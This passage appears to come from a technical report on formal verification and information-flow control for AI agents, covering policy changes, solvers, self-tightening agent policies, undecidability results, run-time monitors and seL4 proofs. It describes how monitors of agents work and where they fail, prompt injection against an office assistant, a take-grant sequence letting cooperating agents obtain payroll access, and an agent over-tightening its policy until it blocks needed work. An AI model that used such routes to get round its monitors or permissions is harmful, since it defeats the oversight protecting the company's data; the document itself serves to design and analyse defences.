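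Policy changes can also leak secrets. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, a program adds Dr Bob to a patient's list of doctors only if the patient has HIV. Anyone who knows of the program and can see the list learns the diagnosis without opening a medical record. RX therefore treats the policy as data with its own labels. The program may make this change only if everyone who can see the list may also know the diagnosis, and only if the patient trusts the information behind the decision. The company could leak a secret in the same way if it gave a bankruptcy lawyer access to the accounts and any employee could ask the assistant who had access.

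### When the specification changes too

A policy change can alter what the assistant has to do as well as which flows are permitted. Suppose the assistant must answer each of the contractor's questions within a day during the project, and must send the contractor nothing afterwards. If a question arrives an hour before the project ends, the assistant may be unable to meet both specifications.

In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Adaptive Program Semantics* (2006) and related work, Zhang and Cheng treat an adaptive program as several ordinary programs, or modes, with transitions between them. They distinguish three kinds of property. Local properties, such as the duty to answer within a day, apply within one mode. Transitional properties govern the move from one mode to another. Global invariants, such as a rule that payroll data never leaves the company, must hold in every mode and during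 every transition.

Zhang and Cheng added an operator to temporal logic, which expresses statements about the order of events, so that it could state transitional properties. The operator links a condition φ that holds up to the switch, a condition ψ that holds from the switch onwards, and a condition Ω on the states just before and after. They used it to describe three ways of switching. The program can wait until it has met its old obligations. It can restrict its old behaviour, for instance by taking no new questions, so that it meets those obligations sooner. Or it can begin the new behaviour while the old is still finishing.

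The third option would let the contractor receive answers after the permission ended. The other two can delay a revocation if an old question takes a long time to answer. For an urgent revocation, the transitional property should therefore cancel the duty to answer, and someone has to decide this and write it down beforehand.

Checking a global invariant one transition at a time soon becomes a lot of work, because ten modes can have up to 90 transitions between them. Rules about single actions allow a shortcut. Suppose a fixed outer boundary forbids sending payroll data outside the company, every policy the company adopts permits only actions within that boundary, and the monitor always applies one complete policy to each action. Then every action stays within the boundary, however often and in whatever order the policies change. The data's labels must survive each change, or the monitor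 could treat payroll data as something else.

Broberg and colleagues write such a condition as a requirement on every sequence of policies P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ that the meta-policy allows:

Φ(P₀) and Φ(P₁) and … and Φ(Pₙ).

The invariant Φ might be that top-secret data never flows to any lower level. Other invariants depend on the order of the policies. For example, a strict Chinese Wall requires that once a policy has allowed data to flow from one company to some place, no later policy may allow data to flow from that place to a competitor.

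A more flexible policy language can give weaker guarantees. Three labels have six possible flows between them, so there are 64 combinations of permitted flows. A system that lets programmers switch freely among all 64 can imitate one that offers only two. But it cannot guarantee that top-secret data never flows to another label, because some of the other combinations permit that.

Some requirements cover many actions, so no boundary on single actions can express them. In *Requirements and Specifications for Adaptive Security*, Tun, Yang and colleagues (2018) give the example of a file-sharing service where an attacker secretly adds his own name to other people's invitations. One of their sample requirements is that owners withdraw fewer than one invitation for every ten they send. This rule applies to the whole record of invitations, so no single invitation can break it. Their system learns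 from past corrections which names to remove. In their tests, catching more attacks also meant more false alarms, so this kind of adaptation improves security without guaranteeing it.

### Asking a solver what a new policy allows

The boundary argument works only if someone checks each new policy. Reading the old and new versions side by side is unreliable, because rules interact. A solver can do the comparison. It takes a logical formula and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The question for a policy change is whether any action a satisfies

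New(a) and not Old(a).

The solver checks whether the new policy permits any action that the old one forbade. It either proves that there is no such action or returns one as a counterexample.

Suppose the old policy lets the assistant email a file outside the company if the file is public. An administrator wants to limit this to approved recipients and also has an outside auditor to think of. The new policy allows an email if the file is public and the recipient is on an approved list, or if the recipient is the auditor. The administrator regards this as a tightening. With P for a public file, L for a listed recipient and A for the auditor, the formula is

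((P and L) or A) and not P,

which simplifies to "A and not P". The solver returns an email that sends the auditor a secret file, such as the payroll. If the administrator meant the auditor to receive only public files, the rule should have been "P and (L or A)". The formula is then false for every action, so the solver confirms that this version is a tightening. The answer covers all possible files and recipients, including ones that nobody thought to test.

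If the company does want the auditor to have the payroll, the new policy really does allow more than the old one, and comparing the two only confirms that. Comparing the new policy with the outer boundary is more useful, because it shows whether the policy still respects the limits that should never change.

NVIDIA has built a check of this kind into OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's network requests, and NVIDIA notes that it can allow a read and block a write through the same service. OpenShell's policy prover either shows that the permissions it models stay within the operator's boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) presents the method as a way to reason about permission changes in long-running agents, where human review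 breaks down at scale. Watson explains it with Z3, a widely used solver, and traces it to earlier work at Amazon's cloud business on proving properties of access policies.

The policy language affects which questions a solver can answer. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (November 2026), Raman explained that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, an open policy language, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable. This means some procedure always finishes with the right answer, though not necessarily quickly.

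A solver's correct answer can still mislead if the formula leaves something out. If a clerk mislabels the payroll file as public, the policy text stays the same, so the solver finds no loosening. The same happens if a rule allows "employees" and the staff directory starts to include contractors. The comparison also treats each action separately, so it doesn't cover the summary in memory unless the formula includes the summary's label. Raman gives a route to temporal policies, whose rules depend on earlier actions, as another reason for choosing Cedar. Such a policy could ban sending mail after reading payroll.

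### Letting the agent tighten its own policy

If a company could reliably test whether a change makes a policy stricter, it could let an agent make such changes to its own policy. In Antahkarana, Soni's open-source agent runtime, the agent may make its policy stricter on its own, but a person must approve any change that makes it looser.

The agent can only propose changes to thresholds and blocked categories. The proposal format has no way to refer to the software that evaluates proposals, so the agent cannot propose changes to it. Fixed code, not the agent, determines whether a proposal tightens or loosens the policy. The code then tests the proposal on recorded cases and a set of prompt injections, and rejects it if the measured effect differs from the predicted one.

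In Soni's demonstration, the agent lowered the risk-score threshold for triggering a notice from 0.80 to 0.59. This tightened the policy, since actions that scored between the two figures now triggered a notice, and the system adopted the change without asking anyone. Raising the threshold again would have needed a person's approval.

The reasoning behind the rule is sound for limits on single actions. If each automatic change only removes permitted actions, the policy always stays within the last version that a person approved, and any boundary that held under that version still holds. L3M similarly keeps a child agent's grant within its parent's. The rule also greatly reduces what an attacker can gain by manipulating the agent's proposals.

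The rule does not protect secrecy in the same way, since removing behaviours can break noninterference. Suppose the assistant emails the contractor a status update every morning, and a new policy blocks the email on days when a confidential budget has not changed. The new policy permits nothing that the old one forbade, so both a solver and Soni's rule would accept it. But the contractor can now tell from the arrival of an email that the budget has changed. To prevent this, the monitor has to treat a decision that depends on secret data as secret too, as RX does with the patient's list of doctors.

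#### What 291 states can show

Soni checked the core of the runtime by building a small model of its control logic and running a checking program on all 291 of the model's reachable states. In every state, an action needed a matching token from an approved decision, no token worked twice, and an agent that a supervisor had stopped took no further action. Because a checker with a bug might approve everything, Soni also tested it on three deliberately faulty models. It found the faults and returned the shortest routes to them, of four, eight and five steps.

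The runtime's next six releases added features including long-term memory, tool use and many agents working in parallel. The core properties held unchanged in each release, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. One release added three capabilities and needed no new invariant.

These results are limited because the model has only 291 states and leaves out the learned component that assigns the risk scores. Checking it would also miss any fault that needs more agents or more tokens than the model contains. Moon and Varshney's proof covers runs of any length, whereas Soni describes an unbounded proof as future work. The three properties checked do not include the rule about tightening, which is supported instead by the format of proposals and by tests.

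The six releases add only limited evidence. The same checker gives the same answer every time it runs on the same model, so the guarantee depends on whether the changed software still matches the model. To test that, Soni replays records of runs through the model. The model accepted a million artificial but legal records and rejected one that Soni had built to bypass the controls. Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded and that passing at each release does not rule out a later release breaking the core.

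#### When tightening does harm

A policy that can tighten but not loosen on its own will eventually block necessary work. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions that trigger a notice from 20% to 41%. The people who read the notices would get about twice as many and might start to ignore them. An attacker could also exploit the rule by sending many emails that look almost like attacks, causing the assistant to tighten its policy until it stopped accepting mail from real suppliers.

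Refusing to act can be dangerous. An automatic change could stop the assistant from sending the security log to the people who would spot an intrusion, or stop a clinic's agent from showing a patient's allergies to a doctor on duty. Either change would count as a tightening and take effect at once, perhaps at night, when nobody was available to reverse it. Duties such as sending the log must therefore be part of the specification, so that a new policy fails the test if it makes them impossible.

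A company could also let the agent undo restrictions it has added to its own policy, as long as a solver confirms that the result stays within the last policy a person approved. Every limit on single actions would be as secure as before, and the agent could recover from an excessive restriction without waiting. But an agent that tightened its policy in response to an attack could be talked into lifting the restriction while the attack was still under way.

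## Which flow properties can be checked mechanically, and at what cost?

A solver can compare two policies because each one is a formula about a single action. It is much harder to predict everything a program might do, or everyone who might eventually gain access to a file. Tools approach such questions through four tasks:

- deciding a property for any program, which means always finishing with the right answer, whatever the program;
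- checking a finite model, by examining every state that a simplified description of the system can reach;
- proving an invariant by induction, one type of step at a time;
- monitoring one run, by allowing or refusing each action as it comes.

For noninterference, the task of deciding is impossible. The other three are routine, but their costs differ enormously.

### A proof from the halting problem

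Suppose a company sells a tool called Secure that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it satisfies noninterference. Take any program P that reads no secrets and sends nothing, and build a longer program from it:

```
run P
send payroll
```

If P finishes, the longer program sends the payroll, so different payroll files produce different outputs and the program violates noninterference. If P runs forever, the longer program never sends anything, so it satisfies noninterference. We could therefore use Secure to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so Secure cannot exist. The same argument rules out a procedure for checking termination-insensitive noninterference, because a program that never finishes satisfies that property too.

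Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs share or all lack. Basin concludes that we should not expect a fully automatic tool that always finishes and correctly verifies all relevant properties of arbitrary systems. A practical tool has to approximate, handle only certain programs or properties, or rely on human help.

Finding leaks is easier than ruling them out. A tool could run a deterministic program on more and more pairs of payroll files, for longer and longer. If some pair leads to two finished runs with different public outputs, the tool will eventually find it. But if the program is secure, the search may never end.

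If a tool is allowed to reject some secure programs, it can always finish and never accept a leaky one. One way is to follow each secret through the program's text and reject the program if any path could carry the secret to a public sink, whether or not the program ever takes that path. This check rejects the two-line program for every choice of P. When P runs forever, the program is secure and the rejection is a harmless mistake.

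### Can a permission ever spread too far?

Permissions that change over time raise a similar problem. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models them as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then runs a fixed list of operations that can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

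Before granting a right, an owner would like to know whether it could spread to people who should not have it. Harrison and colleagues thought a user should at least be able to find this out. Formally, the question is whether any sequence of commands can put the right in a table cell that did not contain it. The owner can always share the file, so the test is informative only if the table omits the owner and other trusted subjects.

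No procedure can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting table. Harrison and colleagues proved this by using permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape.

| Part of the machine | How the table represents it |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject owns the next one |
| The symbol in a cell | A right that the subject has to itself |
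| The machine's state and position | A further right, which only the subject at that position has |
| A move | A command that deletes some of these rights and adds others |
| Moving onto unused tape | A command that also creates a subject |

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore solve the halting problem. Writing a separate procedure for each set of commands is not always possible either, because Harrison and colleagues show that for one set, which imitates a universal Turing machine, no procedure gives the right answer for every starting table.

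Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the paper, but the main result stands. One error was in the argument about whether a right to one particular object, such as the payroll file, can leak, which is probably the version of the question a company would ask. Tripunitara and Li proved that this version is also undecidable. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the problem is still undecidable when deletion is banned and rights can only accumulate.

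Two restrictions make the question decidable. One allows each command only a single operation. Harrison and colleagues thought such systems unrealistic, because no command could both create a file and make its creator the owner. The other bans the creation of subjects and objects, so the table has a fixed size and a finite number of possible states. Even then, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

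These results concern predicting future permissions. A monitor can still enforce today's permissions by looking up one cell of the table before each action. But if agents can start other agents and pass rights to them under arbitrary rules, the company may be unable to predict who could eventually read the payroll.

### Rules of change that allow a quick answer

The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the rules of change. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security a computer can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the model as a response to the undecidability result. It represents permissions as a graph, with arrows for the rights that each subject or object has to others. Only four rules can change the graph:

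- Take: a subject with the take right to something may copy any right that it has.
- Grant: a subject with the grant right to something may give it any right that the subject has.
- Create: a subject may create something new and receive any rights to it.
- Remove: a subject may give up any of its own rights.

Rights can spread further than the arrows suggest. Suppose an archive agent can read the payroll file and the office assistant cannot. The assistant has the grant right to the archive agent, so it can give that agent rights but cannot take any. If both agents cooperate, or an attacker controls both, the assistant can still get access:

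1. The assistant creates a folder, with take and grant rights to it.
2. The assistant gives the archive agent the grant right to the folder.
3. The archive agent gives the folder its right to read the payroll.
4. The assistant takes that right from the folder.

A take arrow also works in both directions between cooperating subjects. In a graph that contains only subjects, one subject can therefore acquire a right that another has if a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A computer can check this by following arrows from the first subject, which takes time proportional to the number of subjects and arrows. Passive objects such as files complicate the conditions, but the test still takes linear time.

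This holds even if subjects can create any number of new objects. A likely reason is that no rule can link two parts of the graph that were not already connected. Take and grant work only along existing arrows, and everything new starts out attached to its creator. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop instead attributes the result to each rule being a single operation. That is doubtful, because the create rule both adds an object and gives its creator rights to it.

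The basic test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which nobody who starts with the right may grant it to anyone else, although they may be tricked into helping in other ways. Another of Snyder's algorithms finds the smallest number of subjects that must take part in a transfer. In a company with many agents, this is the number an attacker would have to control.

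Bishop extends the analysis from rights to information. If one program can write to a folder and another can read it, information can pass between them even though neither gains a right. Bishop adds rules for such paths, and the test still takes linear time. The test counts every possible transfer as having happened, so it can report flows that never occur.

The take-grant model is less flexible than the general one. For instance, it has no rule that gives everyone who completes a training course access to a file. But limiting how a system may change can make its future predictable, and designers of agent systems can choose such limits. In L3M, for example, a child agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, so the most a child can receive when it starts is known in advance, however many children there are.

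### Thirty files and a billion states

Suppose a model of the office assistant's computer contains thirty files, each with a public or a secret label. There are

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

possible combinations of labels. A tool that checked a million combinations per second would need about 18 minutes to go through them all. Every extra file doubles the time, so forty files would take nearly 13 days and fifty would take about 36 years. Model checkers often do much better by handling large groups of states together, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. A check of thirty files also doesn't automatically cover a computer with thirty-one.

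An inductive proof avoids this growth because it needs one case for each type of action, however many files there are. The monitor in Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, has 11 types of action. Suppose we want to prove that every file containing secret data has a secret label. Four of the cases look like this.

| Action | What happens to the labels | Does the invariant survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one file over another | The second file takes the first file's label, joined with a label for its folder | Yes: if the first file is secret, so is the copy |
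| Delete a file | Its label returns to the lowest level | Yes: the file no longer contains anything |
| Read a file into the agent's context | The context takes the join of its own label and the file's | Yes: no file changes |
| Write from the context to a file | The file takes the join of its own label and the context's | Only if the context's label is right |

The last case fails because the invariant allows a context that contains salaries but has a public label, and writing from such a context could put salaries in a public file. The solution is to prove a stronger invariant, that anything containing secret data, whether a file or the context, has a secret label. The write case then works. In the read case, we now have to show that reading a secret file makes the context's label secret, which follows from the join.

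With the stronger invariant, the same 11 cases are enough whether there are thirty files or thirty million. A proof checker can always determine whether a written-out proof is valid. But no procedure can find a strong enough invariant for every program, and people may have to do much of the work of finding one.

### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

A monitor needs neither a list of all states nor a proof about all runs, because it deals only with the run in progress. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies such software can enforce. The analysis covers any mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break the policy, which includes firewalls and most protections in operating systems. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other runs. Schneider concludes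 that it can enforce a policy only if:

- the policy judges each run by itself;
- no later step can repair a violation;
- every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second when the program reads a file and blocks all messages from then on. Checking each action takes very little computation, and the amount does not grow with the length of the run.

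Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so it can't be judged by looking at each run on its own. A monitor can guarantee it only by enforcing a stricter safety property, such as a ban on sending, so it also stops some harmless runs.

Monitors for safety properties are easy to combine. If one monitor protects payroll and another protects customer records, running both enforces both policies, so the company can write and test them separately.

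Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. "The assistant must answer the finance director within a day" is a safety property, because a violation is clear once the day is over. If the rule says only that the assistant must eventually answer, it is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still end with an answer. But even with a deadline, a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot make the assistant answer. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can block an email, but it cannot stop time from passing, so it can only report a missed deadline.

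Monitoring also takes a lot of computation when labels are uncertain. The method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues would have to assign a probability to every combination of facts to find the exact worst-case risk of a leak without assuming independence. Thirty yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Their faster approximation tracks only how pairs of facts vary together, which means 435 pairs for thirty facts.

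### Checking before the run or during it

A static check examines a program's text before the program runs, so it can account for branches that a particular run will skip. Sabelfeld and Russo compared static checks with run-time monitors for a simple language in *From dynamic to static and back*. When each variable keeps the same label throughout, both methods guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference. The static check adds less work at run time, but the monitor accepts more programs because it ignores code that never runs. Monitoring is especially useful when a program generates new code as it runs, as many agents do.

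Fixed labels are inconvenient, because programs often reuse variables. Consider this program:

```
secret = 0
if secret then public = 1
```

The program is safe because its first line overwrites the secret. A check with fixed labels still rejects it, but a flow-sensitive check, which lets a variable's label change from line to line, accepts it.

Once labels can change, monitors lose their advantage over static checks. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no sound monitor working only from the steps a program executes can accept every program that a standard flow-sensitive static check accepts. Fenton's leaking program and two harmless variants show why. In all three, x is secret, y and z start as true with public labels, and the last step sends z.

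| Program | Middle lines | Sends if x is true | Sends if x is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's | if x then y = false; if y then z = false | True | False |
| Variant A | if x then do nothing; if y then z = false | False | False |
| Variant B | if x then y = false; if y then do nothing | True | True |

Neither variant reveals x, and the static check accepts both. Fenton's program carries out the same steps as variant A when x is false and the same steps as variant B when x is true. A monitor that ignores skipped branches cannot distinguish Fenton's program from the matching variant in either case. If it lets both variants finish normally, it must also let Fenton's program send true or false according to x. Any sound monitor of this kind must therefore interfere with at least one of the two harmless variants.

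A hybrid monitor solves the problem by also inspecting the skipped branch. If x is secret, the monitor labels y secret at "if x then y = false" whether or not the assignment runs, because the value of x could have caused y to change. Russo and Sabelfeld show that hybrid monitors can accept more programs than the static check while guaranteeing termination-insensitive noninterference.

Only some agents can benefit from this. CaMeL and SPA have their planners write a program in advance, so a tool can inspect branches that the run will skip. In the plain agent loop, the skipped branch is whatever the model would have requested if it had read something else, so a monitor has no text of that branch to inspect.

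### Turning two runs into one program

The method of checking noninterference by treating two copies of a program as one is called self-composition. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, developed it as an alternative to checks based only on labels. Suppose the assistant's code for acknowledging a message contains a leftover line:

```
reply = payroll_total
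reply = "received"
send reply
```

The program always sends "received", so it leaks nothing. A check with a fixed public label for `reply` would reject it because of the first line. Self-composition instead gives each copy its own variables and adds a comparison at the end:

```
reply1 = total1
reply1 = "received"
reply2 = total2
reply2 = "received"
check reply1 == reply2
```

The original program satisfies noninterference if the check succeeds for all values of the two totals. Standard verification tools can handle this question because it concerns only single runs of the doubled program. Here the check clearly succeeds for all values. If a programmer changed the second line to output whether the total exceeds $500,000, a tool could return totals of $400,000 and $600,000 as a counterexample, which would show the programmer what leaks.

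This method accepts every secure program in principle. It therefore cannot always give an answer, because that would solve the halting problem. Loops are the usual difficulty, because the tool needs an invariant that relates the two copies. The tool compares the copies only if both finish, so a successful proof establishes termination-insensitive noninterference.

Doubling a finite model can square the number of states. A model with 291 states, the size of Soni's, has 84,681 pairs of states, which a computer can check almost instantly. A model with 2³⁰ states has 2⁶⁰ pairs, and checking them one by one at a million pairs a second would take about 36,500 years. An inductive proof about the pair again avoids listing the states, as long as someone can find the invariant.

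With an AI agent, both copies in the doubled program call a language model, which no tool can analyse line by line. As in LLMbda, the proof can treat the model as an unknown function of the conversation, but it must then show that the two copies' public conversations stay identical. If a salary enters one of those conversations, the proof fails, even if the salary would not have changed the real model's output.

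The table compares the main tasks.

| Task | Is it decidable? | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide noninterference for any program | No | No procedure exists | Nothing, which is why it is impossible |
| Check a program's text conservatively | Yes | Low, with little or no work at run time | Some secure programs, which it rejects |
| Predict leaks of rights under arbitrary rules | No | No procedure exists; without creation, the worst case is probably exponential | The flow of information by people who already have rights |
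| Predict leaks of rights under take-grant rules | Yes | Proportional to the size of the graph | Systems that change in other ways |
| Check a finite model | Yes | Often doubles with each two-valued label; comparing two runs can square the number of states | Anything larger than the model or missing from it |
| Prove an invariant by induction | Checking a proof, yes; finding one, not in general | One case for each type of action, plus the search for an invariant | Actions missing from the list, and comparisons between runs unless the proof uses two copies |
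| Monitor one run | Yes, for rules that a program can check at each step | Usually small for each action, but potentially exponential for exact risks with uncertain labels | Other possible runs, so it must enforce a stricter rule to guarantee noninterference |

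## How do security invariants compare with proofs of full correctness?

Before a company can prove anything about the office assistant, someone has to write down what the proof should show. "Payroll data never reaches an outside address" can be written formally in a few lines, because it involves only labels, addresses and the act of sending. "The assistant handles mail well" has no complete formal specification. Writing one would require defining, for every possible email, what counts as a good summary, a fair answer to a complaint or a question that can wait.

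Full specifications are easy to get wrong even for tiny programs. For example, a specification for sorting a list of numbers might require only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites work from 2024 that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

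The short invariant is easier to get right, but it permits a lot of harm. The assistant can obey it and still tell the finance director that the payroll is $480,000 when it is $840,000. It can advise the payroll manager to skip a tax payment, or send an employee's disciplinary record to every manager with permission to open it. None of these emails leaves the company. An attacker who cannot get the payroll out may still send an email that makes the assistant's summary describe a fake invoice as overdue, and a director who trusts the summary may pay it by hand.

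Precise rules can prevent some of these harms. Ordinary code could add up the salaries and insert the total into the summary, and a proof could show that the total always matches the file. No such rule exists for good advice. The contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues can leave such judgements to an agreed expert, such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, but enforcing a contract cannot correct it if it specifies the wrong thing.

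### Both kinds of proof for one kernel

The best measurements of the effort each kind of proof takes come from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel fully controls the hardware, so a single bug in it can do almost any damage. seL4's developers kept it to about 10,000 lines of C. They proved its functional correctness in 2009, then added security proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how much work the proofs took.

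| Work | Effort | What it built on |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years | Earlier kernels of the same family |
| Functional correctness | 20.5 person-years, including 9 on general tools | Specifications at two levels of detail |
| Integrity | 7.4 person-months | The correctness proof |
| Confidentiality | 40.7 person-months | The correctness and integrity proofs, after revisions to both |

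The correctness proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, a more detailed specification that adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code. The proof shows that the code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. Linking the two specifications took 8 person-years, and about 80% of that went into proving invariants. So even a proof of full correctness consists largely of proving invariants, although most of them concern the kernel's internal bookkeeping rather than security.

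In seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token that grants particular rights to that object. The integrity theorem shows that a program can make only the changes its capabilities permit. The confidentiality theorem, a form of noninterference, covers a kernel that an administrator has divided into partitions. It shows that information passes between partitions only where the policy allows.

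The integrity proof took about a thirtieth of the effort of the correctness proof, and the confidentiality proof about a sixth. But both took so little effort because the correctness proof already existed. The team proved integrity for the abstract specification, and the correctness proof extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly for the code would have taken about ten times as long. The confidentiality proof also used the integrity theorem, which shows that a partition cannot change another partition it has no permission to affect.

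*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports a confidentiality proof of 27,756 lines. By 2014, all the proofs and specifications together came to 480,000 lines. The 2013 paper puts the effort for confidentiality at 51 person-months, but the later figure of 40.7 comes from weekly records and is probably more accurate.

A team can avoid the work of a correctness proof by proving security only for a design. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) did this for another type of kernel with about 7,800 lines of proof and 12 person-months. The result covers two levels of specification but no running code, so a coding error could still leak secrets. Linking code to an abstract design takes less work when the monitor is small. Moon and Varshney's harness for PocketFlow has only four kinds of action, so this step was a far smaller job than it was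 for seL4.

The two kinds of proof also revealed different problems. Testing and early use of seL4 had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the correctness proof revealed another 144. The security proofs required only one substantial change to the code, a new scheduler that stops one partition's behaviour from affecting when another runs. They mainly revealed that some configurations of a correct kernel let information leak.

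### How a correct program can leak

For seL4, correctness means that the implementation C can reach only states that the specification A also allows, from any starting state s and for any sequence of steps a:

execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a).

A specification often allows several results, and the implementation may choose among them. Suppose the office assistant has to propose a day for a meeting with a supplier:

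```
specification:   reply = "Tuesday" or "Thursday"
implementation:  reply = "Tuesday" if over_budget else "Thursday"
```

The implementation is correct because the specification allows both replies, but its choice of reply tells the supplier whether payroll is over budget. An implementation that always proposed Tuesday would also be correct and would reveal nothing about payroll. The leak occurs because the specification leaves the choice open and the implementation bases it on a secret. The system in the earlier example, which could output 0, 1 or a secret bit, became insecure in the same way when an update removed its harmless options.

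The same problem came up in seL4. The abstract specification left some choices open, and Murray and colleagues found places where the C code made such a choice using data in the kernel's memory that the specification did not include. Programs could observe these choices. Murray and colleagues changed the specification to define how the kernel makes each one, and revised the correctness proof to match. This took 18.5 person-months, almost as much effort as the 20.4 for the confidentiality proofs.

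Sometimes the specified behavior leaks information, so code that follows the specification exactly leaks it too. For example, seL4 is specified to destroy an object when a program deletes the last capability to it. If two partitions hold capabilities to the same object, the effect of one partition's deletion depends on whether the other still has its own. Murray and colleagues say that nobody had explicitly considered this channel before the security proof exposed it. Their theorem assumes that the system starts with a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, stored where no partition can reach it, so no partition can delete the last one.

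A correctness proof therefore protects secrets only if the specification determines everything an outsider can observe and the behavior it specifies reveals no secrets. The seL4 specification does not describe precise timing, so a partition might still learn something about another, for example from how long a memory access takes after the other partition has used the same cache.

### Can a modest specification stop code injection?

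Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026) that a proof can block attacks its authors never thought of. The essay is mainly about code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's program. In a classic version, the attacker sends more input than fits in the memory reserved for it, and the excess overwrites instructions that the machine will run. Attackers keep finding new methods, so a specification that listed them would soon be out of date.

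Chlipala's argument does not need the list:

1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour, BAD, that a program on this system could carry out.
2. If an attacker could inject any code, the attacker could inject a program that does BAD.
3. The proof shows that no run of the system ever does BAD.
4. The attacker therefore cannot inject arbitrary code.

In one example, an internet service adds positive numbers. Its specification might require correct sums, or only that every output is positive. Proving either would rule out an attacker gaining full control, because such an attacker could make the service return zero, which violates both requirements.

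The argument is valid, but it rules out only attackers who could do BAD. In another of Chlipala's examples, a shopping agent has a bug that makes it repeat its last order instead of handling new requests. According to Chlipala, even a rule against exceeding the credit limit would exclude this bug, since the repeated order might be enormous. But if a separate monitor rejects any order that would exceed the limit, the rule holds in every run, and the agent can still buy the same printer every day until it reaches the limit. An attacker who took over the agent but not the monitor could do the same. A rule that the user must approve each order would stop both.

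The office assistant is in a similar position. A prompt injection resembles code injection, with English as the programming language and the model as the machine that runs it. Proofs that hold for any model assume this attack can succeed and only limit its consequences. Chlipala's argument does apply to the monitor, because an attacker who could run arbitrary code there could send the payroll outside. But the proof must then cover the monitor's real code, including the memory that an oversized input could overwrite, because a proof about an abstract description of the monitor would not rule out such an attack.

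Chlipala concedes that people sometimes overlook a whole aspect of a system when specifying it, such as secrets that leak through timing. An attacker can exploit that leak by measuring response times, without injecting code. Learned components limit the argument more seriously. If a learned component is an implementation detail that the specification does not mention, the argument still covers an attacker who poisons its training data. Either the component cannot affect whether the system meets its specification, or a poisoned version could violate the specification, which the proof has ruled out. But much of current AI relies on the learned system itself to meet the specification, and nobody can prove in advance that it will not behave unexpectedly.

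### Proofs about effects on the world

Some researchers want proofs that cover harm of every kind, including harm from bad advice. The best-known proposal, from the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen.

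The proposal addresses the main weakness of flow limits, since a specification about consequences could forbid an email that misleads the finance director even if it never leaves the company. But the world model would then have to predict what the director does after reading it. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof establishes facts about symbols, not the world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model or measure precisely enough for strong guarantees.

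This objection is stronger when the specification mentions more of the world. Nobody has a mathematical model of a finance director, but a model in which the mail tool sends a message to the listed addresses and nowhere else is small, and engineers can test it. The tool descriptions in proof-carrying contracts are models of this kind. The proposal is therefore realistic for some of the assistant's actions, but not for the quality of its advice.

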